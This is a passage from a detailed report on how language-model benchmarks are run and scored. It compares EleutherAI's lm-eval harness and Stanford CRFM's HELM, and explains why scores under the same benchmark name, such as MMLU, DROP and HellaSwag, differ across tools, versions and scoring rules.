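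Requiring widespread agreement gives some protection, because a trick that only one company uses won't qualify. The paper also advises researchers not to optimize prompts for a particular model, and to disclose how much prompt engineering they did. But all developers benefit from higher scores, so if they find that a certain format raises the scores of large, recent models, they may converge on it without any bad faith. The rule would then make that format the default for small base models that can't handle it.

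The rule also assumes that outsiders know what the trainers do, which is not always true. For ARC, Mistral and Meta probably used the lettered format without documenting it, while the harness's standard task kept the cloze format from the GPT-3 paper, which matched trainers' practice in 2020. For MMLU, the harness used the hybrid format before v0.4.0, as did the teams behind GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon, an open model family from Abu Dhabi. The harness then switched to the benchmark's original letters. Each choice was defensible at the time, but the name MMLU ended up covering two procedures within the same tool.

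Neutrality about what to test also has limits, because a tool without its own list of benchmarks tends to strengthen whichever list is already popular. In principle a user can run anything, but a benchmark without a ready-made task file takes extra work. Since July 2024 the harness has also included the Open LLM Leaderboard's benchmarks as a named group, so a user can run Hugging Face's whole selection by typing one word. That makes it the easiest selection to adopt, even though EleutherAI didn't choose it.

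### CRFM: decide first what to measure

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) argue in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* that benchmarks encode values and set the direction in which a field improves. On this view, gathering whatever datasets already exist is a choice about values, made without much thought. They describe lm-eval, the older test suite SuperGLUE and the crowd-written BIG-bench as collections in which each dataset has a standard framing and one main metric, usually accuracy.

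Their alternative was to first map out the things one might want to test and the qualities one might want a model to have. They then chose a part of this map that was feasible to cover and listed the rest as missing. The gaps they named include question answering in neglected dialects of English and any metric for trustworthiness. The first version covered only English. Readers can disagree with this selection, but they can see what was left out, whereas they can't tell from a table of lm-eval results whether the testers omitted toxicity on purpose or never thought about it.

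A HELM evaluation has three parts:

- **Scenario:** the use case, defined by a task, a domain and a language. Summarizing news articles in English is one scenario.
- **Adaptation:** the procedure that gets a general-purpose model to do the task. In 2022 this was a 5-shot prompt, with the same examples for every model.
- **Metric:** the quality that HELM measures in the model's responses.

Because the framework defines scenarios and metrics separately, CRFM can apply many metrics to one scenario. For example, it can check the same news summaries for accuracy and toxic language. An lm-eval task file can also list several metrics, but it bundles them with the data and the prompt, and whoever writes the file chooses the metrics.

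HELM's original design had seven kinds of metric.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often, or how nearly, the model's answers are right |
| Calibration | Whether its confidence is justified: of the answers it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% should be right |
| Robustness | Worst-case accuracy when the input contains changes such as typos |
| Fairness | Worst-case accuracy when the input changes in ways linked to social groups, such as a switch of dialect |
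| Bias | Whether the text it writes treats social groups unevenly |
| Toxicity | Whether the text it writes is abusive or hateful |
| Efficiency | How much time and computing the model needs |

CRFM measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric across its 16 core scenarios. It added 26 narrower scenarios to examine particular skills and risks, including reasoning, reproducing copyrighted text and writing disinformation.

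Liang and colleagues insist on measuring all the qualities on the same scenarios because they think a separate toxicity test soon becomes an afterthought. Their results give some support to this by showing differences that an accuracy table would have hidden. Microsoft and NVIDIA's 530-billion-parameter TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but small perturbations to the input reduced its accuracy from 72.6% to 38.9%. Meta's OPT needed 1.506 bits per byte to predict tweets in White English and 2.114 for tweets in African American English, about 40% more. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a science test, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag.

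Across all scenarios, though, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated, and measured bias and toxicity were low on average and similar for every model. The seven metrics did not each rank the models differently, so they were useful mainly for identifying exceptions like TNLG v2.

### The coverage gap

CRFM also wanted to show how incomplete existing results were. It tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, or roughly three out of 16. HELM raised this to 96.0%, with the remaining gaps caused by technical problems with some models. The 17.9% is a generous estimate because it counts any published result, regardless of who produced it or how the model was tested.

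The percentage depends on CRFM's choice of scenarios. Some of the 16 had no earlier results for any model, so including them made previous coverage look worse. The original papers on Google's T5 and on an early 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic had no datasets in common, which is stronger evidence of poor coverage because it doesn't depend on CRFM's list. Liang and colleagues don't blame either team, because prompting with a few examples was not yet common practice when Google published T5. But anyone who wanted to know which model was better had no shared results to compare, and several other models had no public results.

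lm-eval addresses this problem by making it easy for anyone to fill a gap, while CRFM filled the gaps itself with one set of prompts. CRFM kept those prompts simple and generic to reward models that respond to plain language without "model-specific incantations". It acknowledged that better prompts would have given better scores and might have changed the findings. Under EleutherAI's top rule, the default would instead be a more elaborate prompt wherever model trainers had agreed on one.

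### HELM Lite and the later leaderboards

The first HELM study took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. They used about 12.2 billion tokens, $38,001 in API fees and some 19,500 hours of GPU time. In December 2023 CRFM released a smaller version, which Liang, Mai and colleagues, in *HELM Lite*, described as a response to a benchmark that had become "quite heavyweight". They made these cuts:

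- Runs with different few-shot examples went from three to one, which makes individual results noisier.
- The tests with altered inputs went, because simple measures of robustness and fairness had tracked accuracy closely.
- Calibration and perplexity went, because many newer APIs don't reveal probabilities.
- A test of information retrieval went because it was very expensive.

CRFM used the space this freed for medicine, law and translation. It also capped each scenario at 1,000 questions and sampled the large benchmarks, taking five of MMLU's 57 subjects and five of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests. HELM Lite's MMLU score therefore covers only a small part of what lm-eval runs as MMLU.

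Only capability scores remained. Dropping calibration was hard to avoid, because no evaluator can measure probabilities that a company does not release. The reason for dropping the altered inputs is weaker. A high correlation across models means accuracy usually predicts robustness, but a user choosing a model needs to know about the exceptions, and CRFM's own study had found a large one.

HELM Lite also moved safety to a separate benchmark, which CRFM planned to build with the AI safety group of MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks. CRFM has since published a HELM Safety leaderboard. The 2022 paper had criticized a similar arrangement, in which accuracy and harm are measured on different tests. There is a practical reason to separate them, because ordinary questions about stories or school science rarely provoke a harmful answer, and users learn little from low toxicity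 on them. But separate tests don't show the trade-offs between a model's qualities on the same tasks, which was HELM's original aim.

HELM Lite ranks models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a scenario, averaged over scenarios. This avoids averaging scores with different units, such as exam accuracy and translation quality. The drawback, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding models can even reverse the order of two models already there. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three scenarios, so that A's win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. Then models C and D are added. Both lose to A and B on the first two scenarios, but on the third they finish below B and above A. A's win rate stays at 0.67 while B's rises to 0.78, so B now ranks above A even though neither model's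 answers have changed.

Chat models posed another problem for HELM Lite because they tend to answer at length, and an automatic scorer can then miss a correct answer. CRFM added generic instructions to its prompts that stressed the required format, and still marked badly formatted answers wrong. GPT-4 Turbo scored below the older GPT-4 because it was worse at following these instructions. CRFM defends the strictness by arguing that a program reading the output needs the right format, even though a person doesn't. That is reasonable for a developer who plans to build the model into software, but someone who wants to know how much medicine the model has learned gets a score that mixes medical knowledge with the ability to follow formatting instructions. The strict scoring was also one reason to expect HELM's scores to be lower than those in developers' own reports, along with the developers'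 use of custom prompts and methods such as voting over several attempts.

By June 2025, Truong, Tu and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, had added a way to ask fewer questions. It uses the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives every test-taker an ability θ and every question a difficulty b on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model with ability 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, about 88% at difficulty −1 and 12% at difficulty 3. The question of difficulty 1 is the most useful of the three because its outcome is the hardest to predict. Adaptive testing estimates a model's ability from its answers so far, picks the next question to match that estimate, and repeats.

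Truong and colleagues estimated difficulties for over 78,000 questions in 22 datasets from five HELM leaderboards, using the answers of 183 models. On held-out data, their method scored 0.83 on a standard measure of prediction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a model they hadn't used for the estimates, on a dataset of online comments. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive selection recovered the model's full-test ability more accurately than random selection did, but this result covers only one model and one dataset. The method also gives different questions to different models, so comparisons depend on accurate difficulty estimates. A model that has seen the hard questions in training, or is strong in law and weak in maths, doesn't fit well on a single scale of ability.

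Since then HELM has added separate leaderboards for particular purposes. Stanford CRFM published one for long texts in September 2025 and one for Arabic that December. HELM Arabic combines seven existing benchmarks, including a safety test written for the Arab region. It labels answer options with Arabic letters. It gives no few-shot examples because all the models it tests are instruction-tuned. CRFM turned off optional reasoning modes and excluded models that can't answer without one, so the ranking omits some frontier models.

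CRFM produced HELM Arabic with Arabic.AI, a company whose LLM-X model ranked first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. The result may well be right, since a company that specializes in Arabic should do well on Arabic tests. Readers would still want to check it, and they can because CRFM publishes every request and response. Without those records, the leaderboard would be hard to distinguish from the advertising that Biderman and colleagues complain about.

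### How the two tools compare in use

| | lm-eval | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | The user picks tasks or writes new ones | CRFM fixes the scenarios and metrics of each leaderboard |
| Closed models | If the API hides probabilities, only tasks with written answers will run | CRFM has included them since 2022, and HELM Lite needs no probabilities |
| Default scoring | Log-likelihood for most multiple-choice tasks | In HELM Lite, the text that the model writes |
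| Cost | Each user pays for their own runs | CRFM runs the leaderboards, with some API credits from developers |
| Outputs | The user can save and upload them | CRFM publishes all prompts and responses |
| New tests | Anyone can propose a task or keep one private | Anyone can use the framework, but CRFM decides what enters a leaderboard |

The groups score models differently largely because they care about different models. EleutherAI began with base models whose weights it had, so it could read their probabilities. CRFM wanted to include the best commercial models. In 2022 it could still measure calibration on many of them, but as companies withdrew access to probabilities it had to rely on written answers. lm-eval can score written answers too, but its older multiple-choice defaults remain better suited to open models.

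Biderman and colleagues point out that API fees fall hardest on independent researchers, whose assessments would be the most credible. HELM spares them some of that cost by publishing model outputs, which they can download and score by a different rule without paying to run GPT-4 again. But they have to wait for CRFM to test the model they care about. HELM Lite also relied on free API credits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies whose models it ranked. Nothing suggests that the credits influenced the results, but they show that a university group needs the cooperation of the companies it evaluates.

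A developer can use lm-eval to test a model on the day it finishes training. Whether anyone else can check the result depends on the developer, because lm-eval produces a score that the developer can report even without saving the model's outputs.

### Why CRFM also uses lm-eval

CRFM keeps its own copy of EleutherAI's harness. According to an Ecosyste.ms record from September 2025, CRFM created the copy in February that year and last changed it on 28 August. It had four proposed code changes, all from one contributor. The copy serves Marin, an open project that trains language models with CRFM's training library, Levanter. Marin uses it for multiple-choice tests, both at intervals during training and on finished models, according to the project's *Evaluation Overview*. HELM isn't among the three main evaluation methods the page describes.

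Accuracy can stay flat while a model's probabilities improve, so Marin tracks several figures computed from the probabilities themselves. One is the log of the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the options:

choice log-probability = log P(correct) − log Σ P(option)

For the lettered plant question, where the correct letter B had a log-probability of −1.8, this gives about −1.0, or a share of 37%. If further training raised the share to 45%, accuracy wouldn't change, since B was already in first place, but this figure would. Marin also tracks the bits per byte of the correct answer. (Its page multiplies by ln 2 in that formula, where converting to bits requires dividing, so anyone comparing the figures with another tool's should check the code.)

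In its more recent instructions, Marin tests finished models with Evalchemy, an evaluation program that accepts lm-eval task definitions, and Harbor, which handles agent tests. Marin still offers a suite of 14 log-likelihood and short-answer tests that works on base models.

The centre that built HELM also uses lm-eval when it needs to evaluate an unfinished base model quickly. HELM Lite's smaller set of scenarios and its reliance on written answers suit published comparisons of finished models. The two groups disagree about what a public comparison should contain, but in practice their tools serve different purposes, and a research group can sensibly use both.

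### The critics: winning the benchmark lottery

The critics care less about which group chooses the tests than about what happens once everyone has adopted them. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that a new method looks successful if it happens to suit the benchmarks the field currently respects. Many researchers then work on tuning that method, and its scores rise further. A rival that suits different tests never gets the same attention. Nobody can say how good it would have become with equal effort, so the original choice of benchmarks is never tested.

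Dehghani and colleagues' main experiment uses SuperGLUE, which averages a model's scores on eight language tasks. They took existing results for about 55 models and recomputed the ranking for different subsets of tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three or top five.

This shows that rankings among these models are fragile, but not that they are arbitrary. Most of the 55 were variations on a single kind of network and presumably had similar abilities. When models are that close, chance errors on a few questions will reshuffle the top five even if all the tasks measure the same thing. A much better model would probably lead on most subsets. The experiment also provides no evidence on whether the rankings changed which projects researchers chose, which is the more serious part of the lottery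 claim.

Averaging also biases rankings toward models that are decent at everything, because a model that does very badly on any one task gets a low average however good it is at the others. Dehghani and colleagues compare this to joining the tasks with the word "and", as if a model had to do well on all of them. A company that needs a translation system has no use for that requirement, but it may never look at a specialist model halfway down the table.

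In *Lessons from the Trenches*, Biderman and colleagues extend the lottery argument from the choice of tests to the choice of format. On ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX-20B scores 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% in the lettered format, where guessing would give about 25%. OpenAI happened to use the cloze format for ARC in 2020. If OpenAI had used letters, EleutherAI would have seen its model perform at about chance and might well have blamed the Pile, the dataset it had built for training. It could then have spent months repairing data that had nothing wrong with it. This misdiagnosis is hypothetical, but the measured scores show how a default setting could misdirect research without anyone trying to game a ranking.

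A different objection concerns what benchmark scores mean. In the position paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticize the habit of treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general intelligence. Their concern is construct validity, or whether a test measures what its users say it measures. A high score on exam questions in 57 subjects is evidence of how well a model answers such questions, but treating it as a measure of general knowledge or intelligence requires an argument beyond the score itself.

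A tool that runs hundreds of benchmarks, all short texts with short answers, covers that kind of task thoroughly but provides little evidence of how well a model does work that takes a week. CRFM's list of missing scenarios partly addresses this by discouraging readers from assuming that the tests cover everything. The list has less effect once the results appear as a ranking with one number per model, since few people who look up the winner will go on to read about the gaps.

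Biderman and colleagues concede much of this. They regret that the people who build models and benchmarks have mostly ignored the debate about validity, and report that many practitioners trust an hour of using a model at least as much as its benchmark scores. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, collects such impressions on a large scale, and its rankings often differ from those of standard benchmarks. People's votes are also biased, but the site's popularity suggests that users weren't getting what they needed from exam-style benchmarks.

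The critics want to keep shared tests. Dehghani and colleagues credit common benchmarks with a large part of machine learning's progress. They say that in fields without them, such as recommender systems and reinforcement learning, researchers have more freedom to choose tasks and settings that suit their method. Dehghani and colleagues call this rigging the lottery. They recommend clearer guidelines, tests of statistical significance and benchmarks that change over time. lm-eval prints standard errors, which help with significance testing, and CRFM always intended HELM to be a "living benchmark". Both tools therefore reduce the freedom to rig results, but they also increase the influence of whichever tests become popular.

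### Where the views part

EleutherAI's position depends heavily on the claim that shared code produces comparable scores. The harness is worth standardizing on if two teams that run the same task on the same model get the same score. If differences in versions, back ends and undocumented settings often change the score, then readers can't assume that results reported under the same task name are comparable, and CRFM's practice of publishing every prompt and response looks necessary.

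The three views also differ on what counts as a neutral prompt format. EleutherAI follows the trainers' format, CRFM gives every model the same plain prompt, and Gu and colleagues proposed another standard, OLMES, in 2024. According to the lottery argument, each of these will favour some models over others. The choice of format matters much more if it reverses the models' ranking than if it shifts every model's score by two points.

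The SuperGLUE experiment can't show whether public rankings changed what developers do. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers trained their models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, down to the separators between parts of the prompt. That supports the critics, but it doesn't show how common the practice was, or whether scores also rose because the models had improved.

The disagreement about choosing tests has its most serious consequences in safety testing. CRFM first measured harm alongside ability and later separated the two. EleutherAI accepts the safety tests people contribute and takes no position on which ones developers should run. Raji and colleagues' objection matters especially here, because overestimating a model's knowledge of geography leads to a few wrong answers, but someone who reads a good score on a bias test as proof that a model is fair may use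 the model to make decisions about people.

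## Why scores under one benchmark name differ

In mid-2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA-65B, the largest of Meta's first Llama models, scored about 15 points lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. It also scored below the smaller Falcon-40B. Some users suspected that Meta had withheld its best settings or exaggerated its results. Others ran the test with HELM and reported roughly Meta's figure in *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, a discussion on the leaderboard's site. This suggested that the gap came from the harness.

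### The 2023 MMLU dispute

Hugging Face then ran eight open models through three programs: the code published by MMLU's creators, HELM, and the January 2023 version of the harness. It reported the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* Every program put five worked examples in the prompt and listed the options as A to D. The wording of the prompts differed slightly, and so did the rule for deciding what the model had answered.

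| | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | Names the subject | Names the subject | None |
| Before the question | Nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | Nothing | Nothing | "Choices:" |
| The model's answer | The most probable of the four letters | The letter that the model writes | The most probable of the four full answers |

On the plant question discussed earlier, the model gave B the highest probability of the four letters, but its most probable next token was "The". The original code would mark the model right because it ignores every token except the four letters. HELM would mark it wrong. The harness would add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer instead of comparing the letters' probabilities. Hugging Face describes the scored text as the letter followed by the answer, though one of the harness's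 developers gave an example with the answer alone.

The table gives the MMLU scores in percent. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Model | HELM | Harness, January 2023 | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.1 | 37.7 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 35.0 | 25.4 |
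| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

Hugging Face's table shows that the ranking depended on the program used. Falcon-40B came first in the harness but third in the other two programs, behind LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-30B. One participant in the first discussion had argued that the absolute numbers were unimportant, because every model received the same prompt and the ranking would hold. A harness developer agreed that the choice shouldn't matter, but added that "if it does matter that's a condemnation of our eval benchmarks".

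HELM and the original code agree to within 2.4 points on every model, even though HELM's rule is stricter. This is probably because all five worked examples end in a letter, so these models nearly always wrote a letter too. The wording of the prompt also seems to have mattered little. The researcher who implemented MMLU for the LLaMA paper posted Meta's prompt, which contained only the question, the options and "Answer:". The original code's prompt also had a line naming the subject, yet the original code gave LLaMA-13B 47.0%, compared with 46.9% in the paper, and matched the paper's 35.1% for LLaMA-7B.

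GPT-NeoX-20B, Falcon-7B and RedPajama score close to chance when tested on answer letters, but 33% to 35% under the old harness rule, which used full answers. These models had apparently learned some of the material but couldn't match an answer to its letter. The old rule also narrowed the range of scores, with the best and worst models 19 points apart in the harness and 38 in the other two programs.

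Hugging Face considered choosing whichever program gave the highest average, reasoning that it would best bring out what the models could do. It thought this would favor the original code, although Hugging Face's own table shows a slightly higher average for HELM (42.6% against 42.3%). It also worried that comparing only the four answer letters gives weak models too much help.

A contributor known as ollmer rewrote the harness's MMLU task to compare the four letters, as the original code did. According to the first discussion, the new version gave LLaMA-13B 46.9%, the same as in Meta's paper, and LLaMA-7B 32.2%, still about three points too low. Hugging Face adopted the new code and recomputed its leaderboard. MMLU scores from the harness before that change are not comparable with later ones, and are probably much too low for strong models.

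### Splitting the answer into tokens

The scoring rule explains only part of the gap. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, another discussion on the leaderboard's site, users reported that the way the harness encoded prompts and answers put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. One user estimated that newer code would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average and bring LLaMA-65B to 63.7%. The same user found it strange that only LLaMA models were affected. A likely explanation is that LLaMA's tokenizer adds a space marker to the start of every string, so an answer encoded separately from its prompt can become a token sequence that the model rarely saw in training.

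This fault complicates Hugging Face's comparison. The old harness scored LLaMA-30B 12.7 points lower than the original code did, but scored Falcon-40B, a model of similar strength, only 3.1 points lower. The same scoring rule applied to both models, so part of LLaMA's drop may have come from tokenization. The table doesn't show how much came from tokenization and how much from the scoring rule.

EleutherAI lists the tokenization fix among the changes in v0.4.0, so anyone who installed a numbered release instead of the current code still had the bug until late 2023.

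The position of the space before the answer still affects newer models' scores. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 open models on MMLU, first with the space after "Answer:" in the prompt and only the letter scored, then with the space and letter scored as one token. Scoring them together gave higher accuracy for every model, and the gain was statistically significant for all but two. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5% to 63.9%. On HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. The effect on accuracy was not significant when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

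The choice also changed which model came first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored higher with the bare letter (82.3% to Qwen 2.5 72B's 81.9%), while Qwen scored higher with the joined token (83.2% to 82.6%). The sample of questions alone gives each score a 95% margin of about 0.6 points, so the two models were close to level under either method. *Mind the Gap* recommends the joined token, which the harness uses, and reports that Hugging Face's evaluation library, Lighteval, is inconsistent from one dataset to another.

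### Averaging and other arithmetic

MMLU's official score is a micro average, the mean over all 14,042 questions. A macro average is the mean of the 57 subject scores. If a model gets 50% on a subject with 1,500 questions and 80% on a subject with 100, its micro average over the two subjects is 51.9% and its macro average is 65%.

The leaderboard used the macro average, as its staff confirmed in the thread *MMLU blog post discussion*. But since v0.4.2, the harness has weighted each part of a group by its size.

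Micro and macro averages usually differ little for real models, because a model that is good at one subject tends to be good at the others. In *Challenges in Reproducing LLM Evaluation Results*, Feinn (2024) measured Llama 3.1 8B at 66.6% with the micro average and 67.0% with the macro average, while Meta had published 73.0%. Averaging explains only 0.4 points of the 6.4-point gap between Feinn's micro average and Meta's score. The other six points are almost half the gap between Meta's published scores for its 8B and 70B models.

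Even people who followed the leaderboard's instructions couldn't always reproduce its figures. ykoreeda (2023), in *MMLU reproducibility issue*, averaged the subject scores from a local run and did not get the published number. Hugging Face replied that the displayed score was a plain average, but that it also processed the harness's output with code of its own. win7785, in *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, ran LLaMA-7B on the exact revision of the harness that Hugging Face had named and got a score 2.7 points below the leaderboard's. LLaMA-7B had at least six different MMLU scores that year:

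| How the tester got LLaMA-7B's score | MMLU, % |
|---|---|
| Harness, first version of the new MMLU task | 32.2 |
| HELM | 33.9 |
| Harness, January 2023 | 34.2 |
| Original code, and Meta's paper | 35.1 |
| Harness at the leaderboard's stated revision, run by win7785 | 35.6 |
| The leaderboard's own display | 38.3 |

Scores for the same model weights span 6.1 points, while the margin of error from the sample of questions is only about 0.8 points in either direction.

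Sometimes two scores are the same result on different scales. A user who posted *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores* got 18.61 for Llama 2 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, where the leaderboard showed 9.57. Version 2 of the leaderboard rescaled its scores so that guessing counts as zero. With a guessing rate of 10%, the user's score becomes (18.61 − 10) / 90, or 9.57%, which matches the published score. The user's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, was also lower than the published one (18.48 against 25.19), but rescaling does not explain that difference.

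### How DROP's scoring failed

In DROP, a model reads a paragraph and answers questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic, writing each answer as free text. Hugging Face added DROP to the leaderboard in late 2023 and removed it within weeks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* reports that most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did very well on the other benchmarks.

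The score was an F1, which compares the words in the response with the words in the stored answer. With precision P, the share of the response's words that are in the stored answer, and recall R, the share of the stored answer's words that are in the response:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Before comparing words, the code converts numbers to a standard form, so that 10 becomes 10.0. It failed to do this when a line break followed the number. In Hugging Face's example, the stored answer was 10, and the model wrote 10, followed by a blank line and the start of another passage. The code turned the stored answer into 10.0 but left the model's 10 unchanged, so the two did not match and a correct answer scored zero.

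Fixing the conversion would not have been enough, because the harness stopped each response at the first full stop. After a correct answer, a good base model copied the pattern of the prompt and started the next passage, so its response continued to the end of that passage's first sentence. The models that copied the pattern most closely lost the most. In the census example, the response contains seven distinct words after processing, and only one is the answer. Even with the number recognized, P would be 1/7 and R would be 1, for an F1 of 0.25.

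Ending responses at a full stop also cut off decimal answers, so a model writing 12.25 was left with 12. Hugging Face examined five models with the Zeno team, which makes tools for exploring model outputs, and none of them got a decimal answer right.

The errors affected the overall ranking. The leaderboard averaged seven tests at the time, so a 20-point difference on DROP moved a model's average by almost 3 points. One user complained that a lead of that size had put Qwen 14B above the much larger Falcon-180B, which the user had found far better in practice.

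Hugging Face tested a fix by cutting each saved response at the first line break and scoring it again. DROP scores then correlated with models' other scores, as expected. But this could not fix responses that had stopped in the middle of a number, and Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. The last full update had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP, so Hugging Face removed the benchmark instead.

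The harness had followed DROP's official code closely, as EleutherAI's guidelines recommend when model trainers have not agreed on a procedure. But that code was poorly suited to models that keep generating text after they have answered.

GSM8K had a similar fault to DROP. The harness treated a colon as the end of the response, which cut off models that introduce their working with a phrase like "Here is the solution:". Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* says that this unfairly lowered the scores of many verbose models. The second leaderboard also had trouble checking maths answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models with a better answer checker. Leaderboard maths scores from before February 2025 may be uncorrected, so they are worth checking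 before they are cited.

### Engines and library versions

The engine is the program that runs the model, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library or vLLM. Engines add up the same numbers in different orders, which produces tiny rounding differences. These hardly affect log-likelihood scoring. In generative scoring, though, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything it writes after that token may change.

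Salamandra's developers found much larger differences when testing their family of models for Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and other European languages. On FLORES-200, a translation benchmark, some models that scored about 30 to 40 BLEU with Transformers scored only about 10 to 20 with vLLM. Rounding is unlikely to halve a translation score, so a fault in passing the prompt or ending the output seems more likely. Other changes of library version or engine sometimes moved their harness scores by less than 1 or 2%. The developers decided not to use vLLM for the harness and published their random seed and library versions.

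Even the batch size, the number of questions the engine processes together, can change the score. One leaderboard user got an F1 of 0.206 on DROP with two questions per batch and 0.146 with eight. Hugging Face ran one question at a time.

EleutherAI has since fixed several faults in the harness's connection to vLLM. Version 0.4.10 corrected a one-token error in the maximum length. The v0.4.12 notes by Sutawika and colleagues list a fix for reasoning models. The harness had been passing each task's stop strings to vLLM. A blank line is a common stop string, and models often write blank lines in their reasoning, so the output could end before the model reached its answer. Version 0.4.12 also requires a recent release of vLLM. The Salamandra results may therefore no longer hold, but a reader can't tell without knowing which versions of the harness and vLLM produced a score.

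Tasks change between versions too. MMLU-Pro alone has had at least three changes to its prompt:

- Version 0.4.5 added line breaks to the task's description but left the leaderboard's variant alone, according to the copy of the notes kept by Safety CLI. The harness then had two MMLU-Pro tasks with slightly different prompts.
- Version 0.4.10 removed a stray space at the start of some text, as Sutawika and colleagues record.
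- Version 0.4.12 fixed a fault in how the task worked with chat templates.

A chat template divides text into turns and marks each as the user's or the model's. Chat models learn from text in this form. In a few-shot prompt, each worked answer belongs in a model turn, so that it looks like something the model wrote earlier. MMLU-Pro's answers had been ending up in the user's turn, as if the user were answering their own questions. The release notes don't give the effect on scores for any of the three changes, so someone comparing a 2024 score with a 2026 score can't tell how much the changes matter, though the effect may be small.

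### OpenCompass and the harness

Differences between tools can be larger than any of those between versions. Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, compared the scoring methods of OpenCompass and the harness on four models: three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral-7B. They kept the prompts the same and gave no worked examples. OpenCompass compared the probabilities of the letters, while the harness methods compared full answers, either raw or with length normalization. For Llama 2 70B, they found these accuracies in percent:

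| Scoring | HellaSwag | MedQA | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (OpenCompass) | 82.3 | 25.1 | 66.5 | 61.2 |
| Full answers, raw | 64.8 | 50.8 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Full answers, per token | 82.8 | 47.1 | 62.8 | 63.6 |
| Full answers, per byte | 83.8 | 47.0 | 61.4 | 60.6 |

Pimentel and colleagues report gaps of 5 to 26 percentage points. The largest is on MedQA, a set of medical board exam questions, where Llama 2 70B scored 25.1% with letters and 50.8% with full answers.

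All four models scored between 22.9% and 25.1% on MedQA with letter scoring, which is close to guessing. They include a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model, and all did much better on MMLU with the same method, so the MedQA test probably failed to elicit the models' answers. The 26-point gap is therefore better evidence that letter scoring can fail without worked examples than that the two tools normally disagree by so much.

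The HellaSwag result is more worrying in everyday use because the harness itself reports both the raw and per-byte scores, side by side and 19 points apart. If a paper reports only one of them as "HellaSwag accuracy", readers have to guess which. Normalization raised every model's score on HellaSwag and lowered it on MedQA and MMLU, so no simple correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

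The paper's text doesn't always match its table. The text gives Mistral-7B's range on MMLU as 61.4% to 65.8%, but those figures belong to Llama 2 70B, and the table gives Mistral-7B's range as 52.5% to 61.8%. The text also says that Llama 2 70B beat every other model on every benchmark, but Mistral-7B led 64.6% to 61.2% on OpenBookQA when answers were scored by letter, so the scoring method changed a ranking. The harness results are partly out of date because the paper describes the full-answer method that the harness used for MMLU before mid-2023.

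### Developers' claims and HELM's scores

In 2024 CRFM checked developers' published MMLU scores against its own. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang ran 25 models on all 57 subjects with the same five examples per subject, and required each model to write the letter of its answer. Most scores were close to the published ones, and the largest difference was 5.0 points.

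HELM's scores were lower than the developers' for all eight models available only through an API, by 3.1 points on average. Claude 2.1 scored 73.5% on HELM against a published 78.5%, and GPT-4 scored 82.4% against 86.4%. For the 17 models with public weights, HELM's scores were on average half a point higher than the developers'. Mistral-7B was the main exception, at 56.6% against a published 60.1%.

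One possible reason is that companies with closed models chose more favourable prompts, which nobody outside could check. Mai and Liang complain that developers seldom published their full prompts, and that OpenAI and Google had tested some models on internal versions that outsiders could not use. But HELM's method may also have disadvantaged these models. Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences when HELM required a single letter, so CRFM had to add an instruction to its prompt. The API for Claude 2 rejected the standard prompt and needed another format. The comparison can't show how much of the 3.1 points came from each cause.

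Comparing scores obtained by different methods can also mislead. Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% on MMLU with the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, but Gemini's score came from a procedure that sampled several chains of reasoning, while GPT-4's came from an ordinary 5-shot prompt. With a 5-shot prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4.

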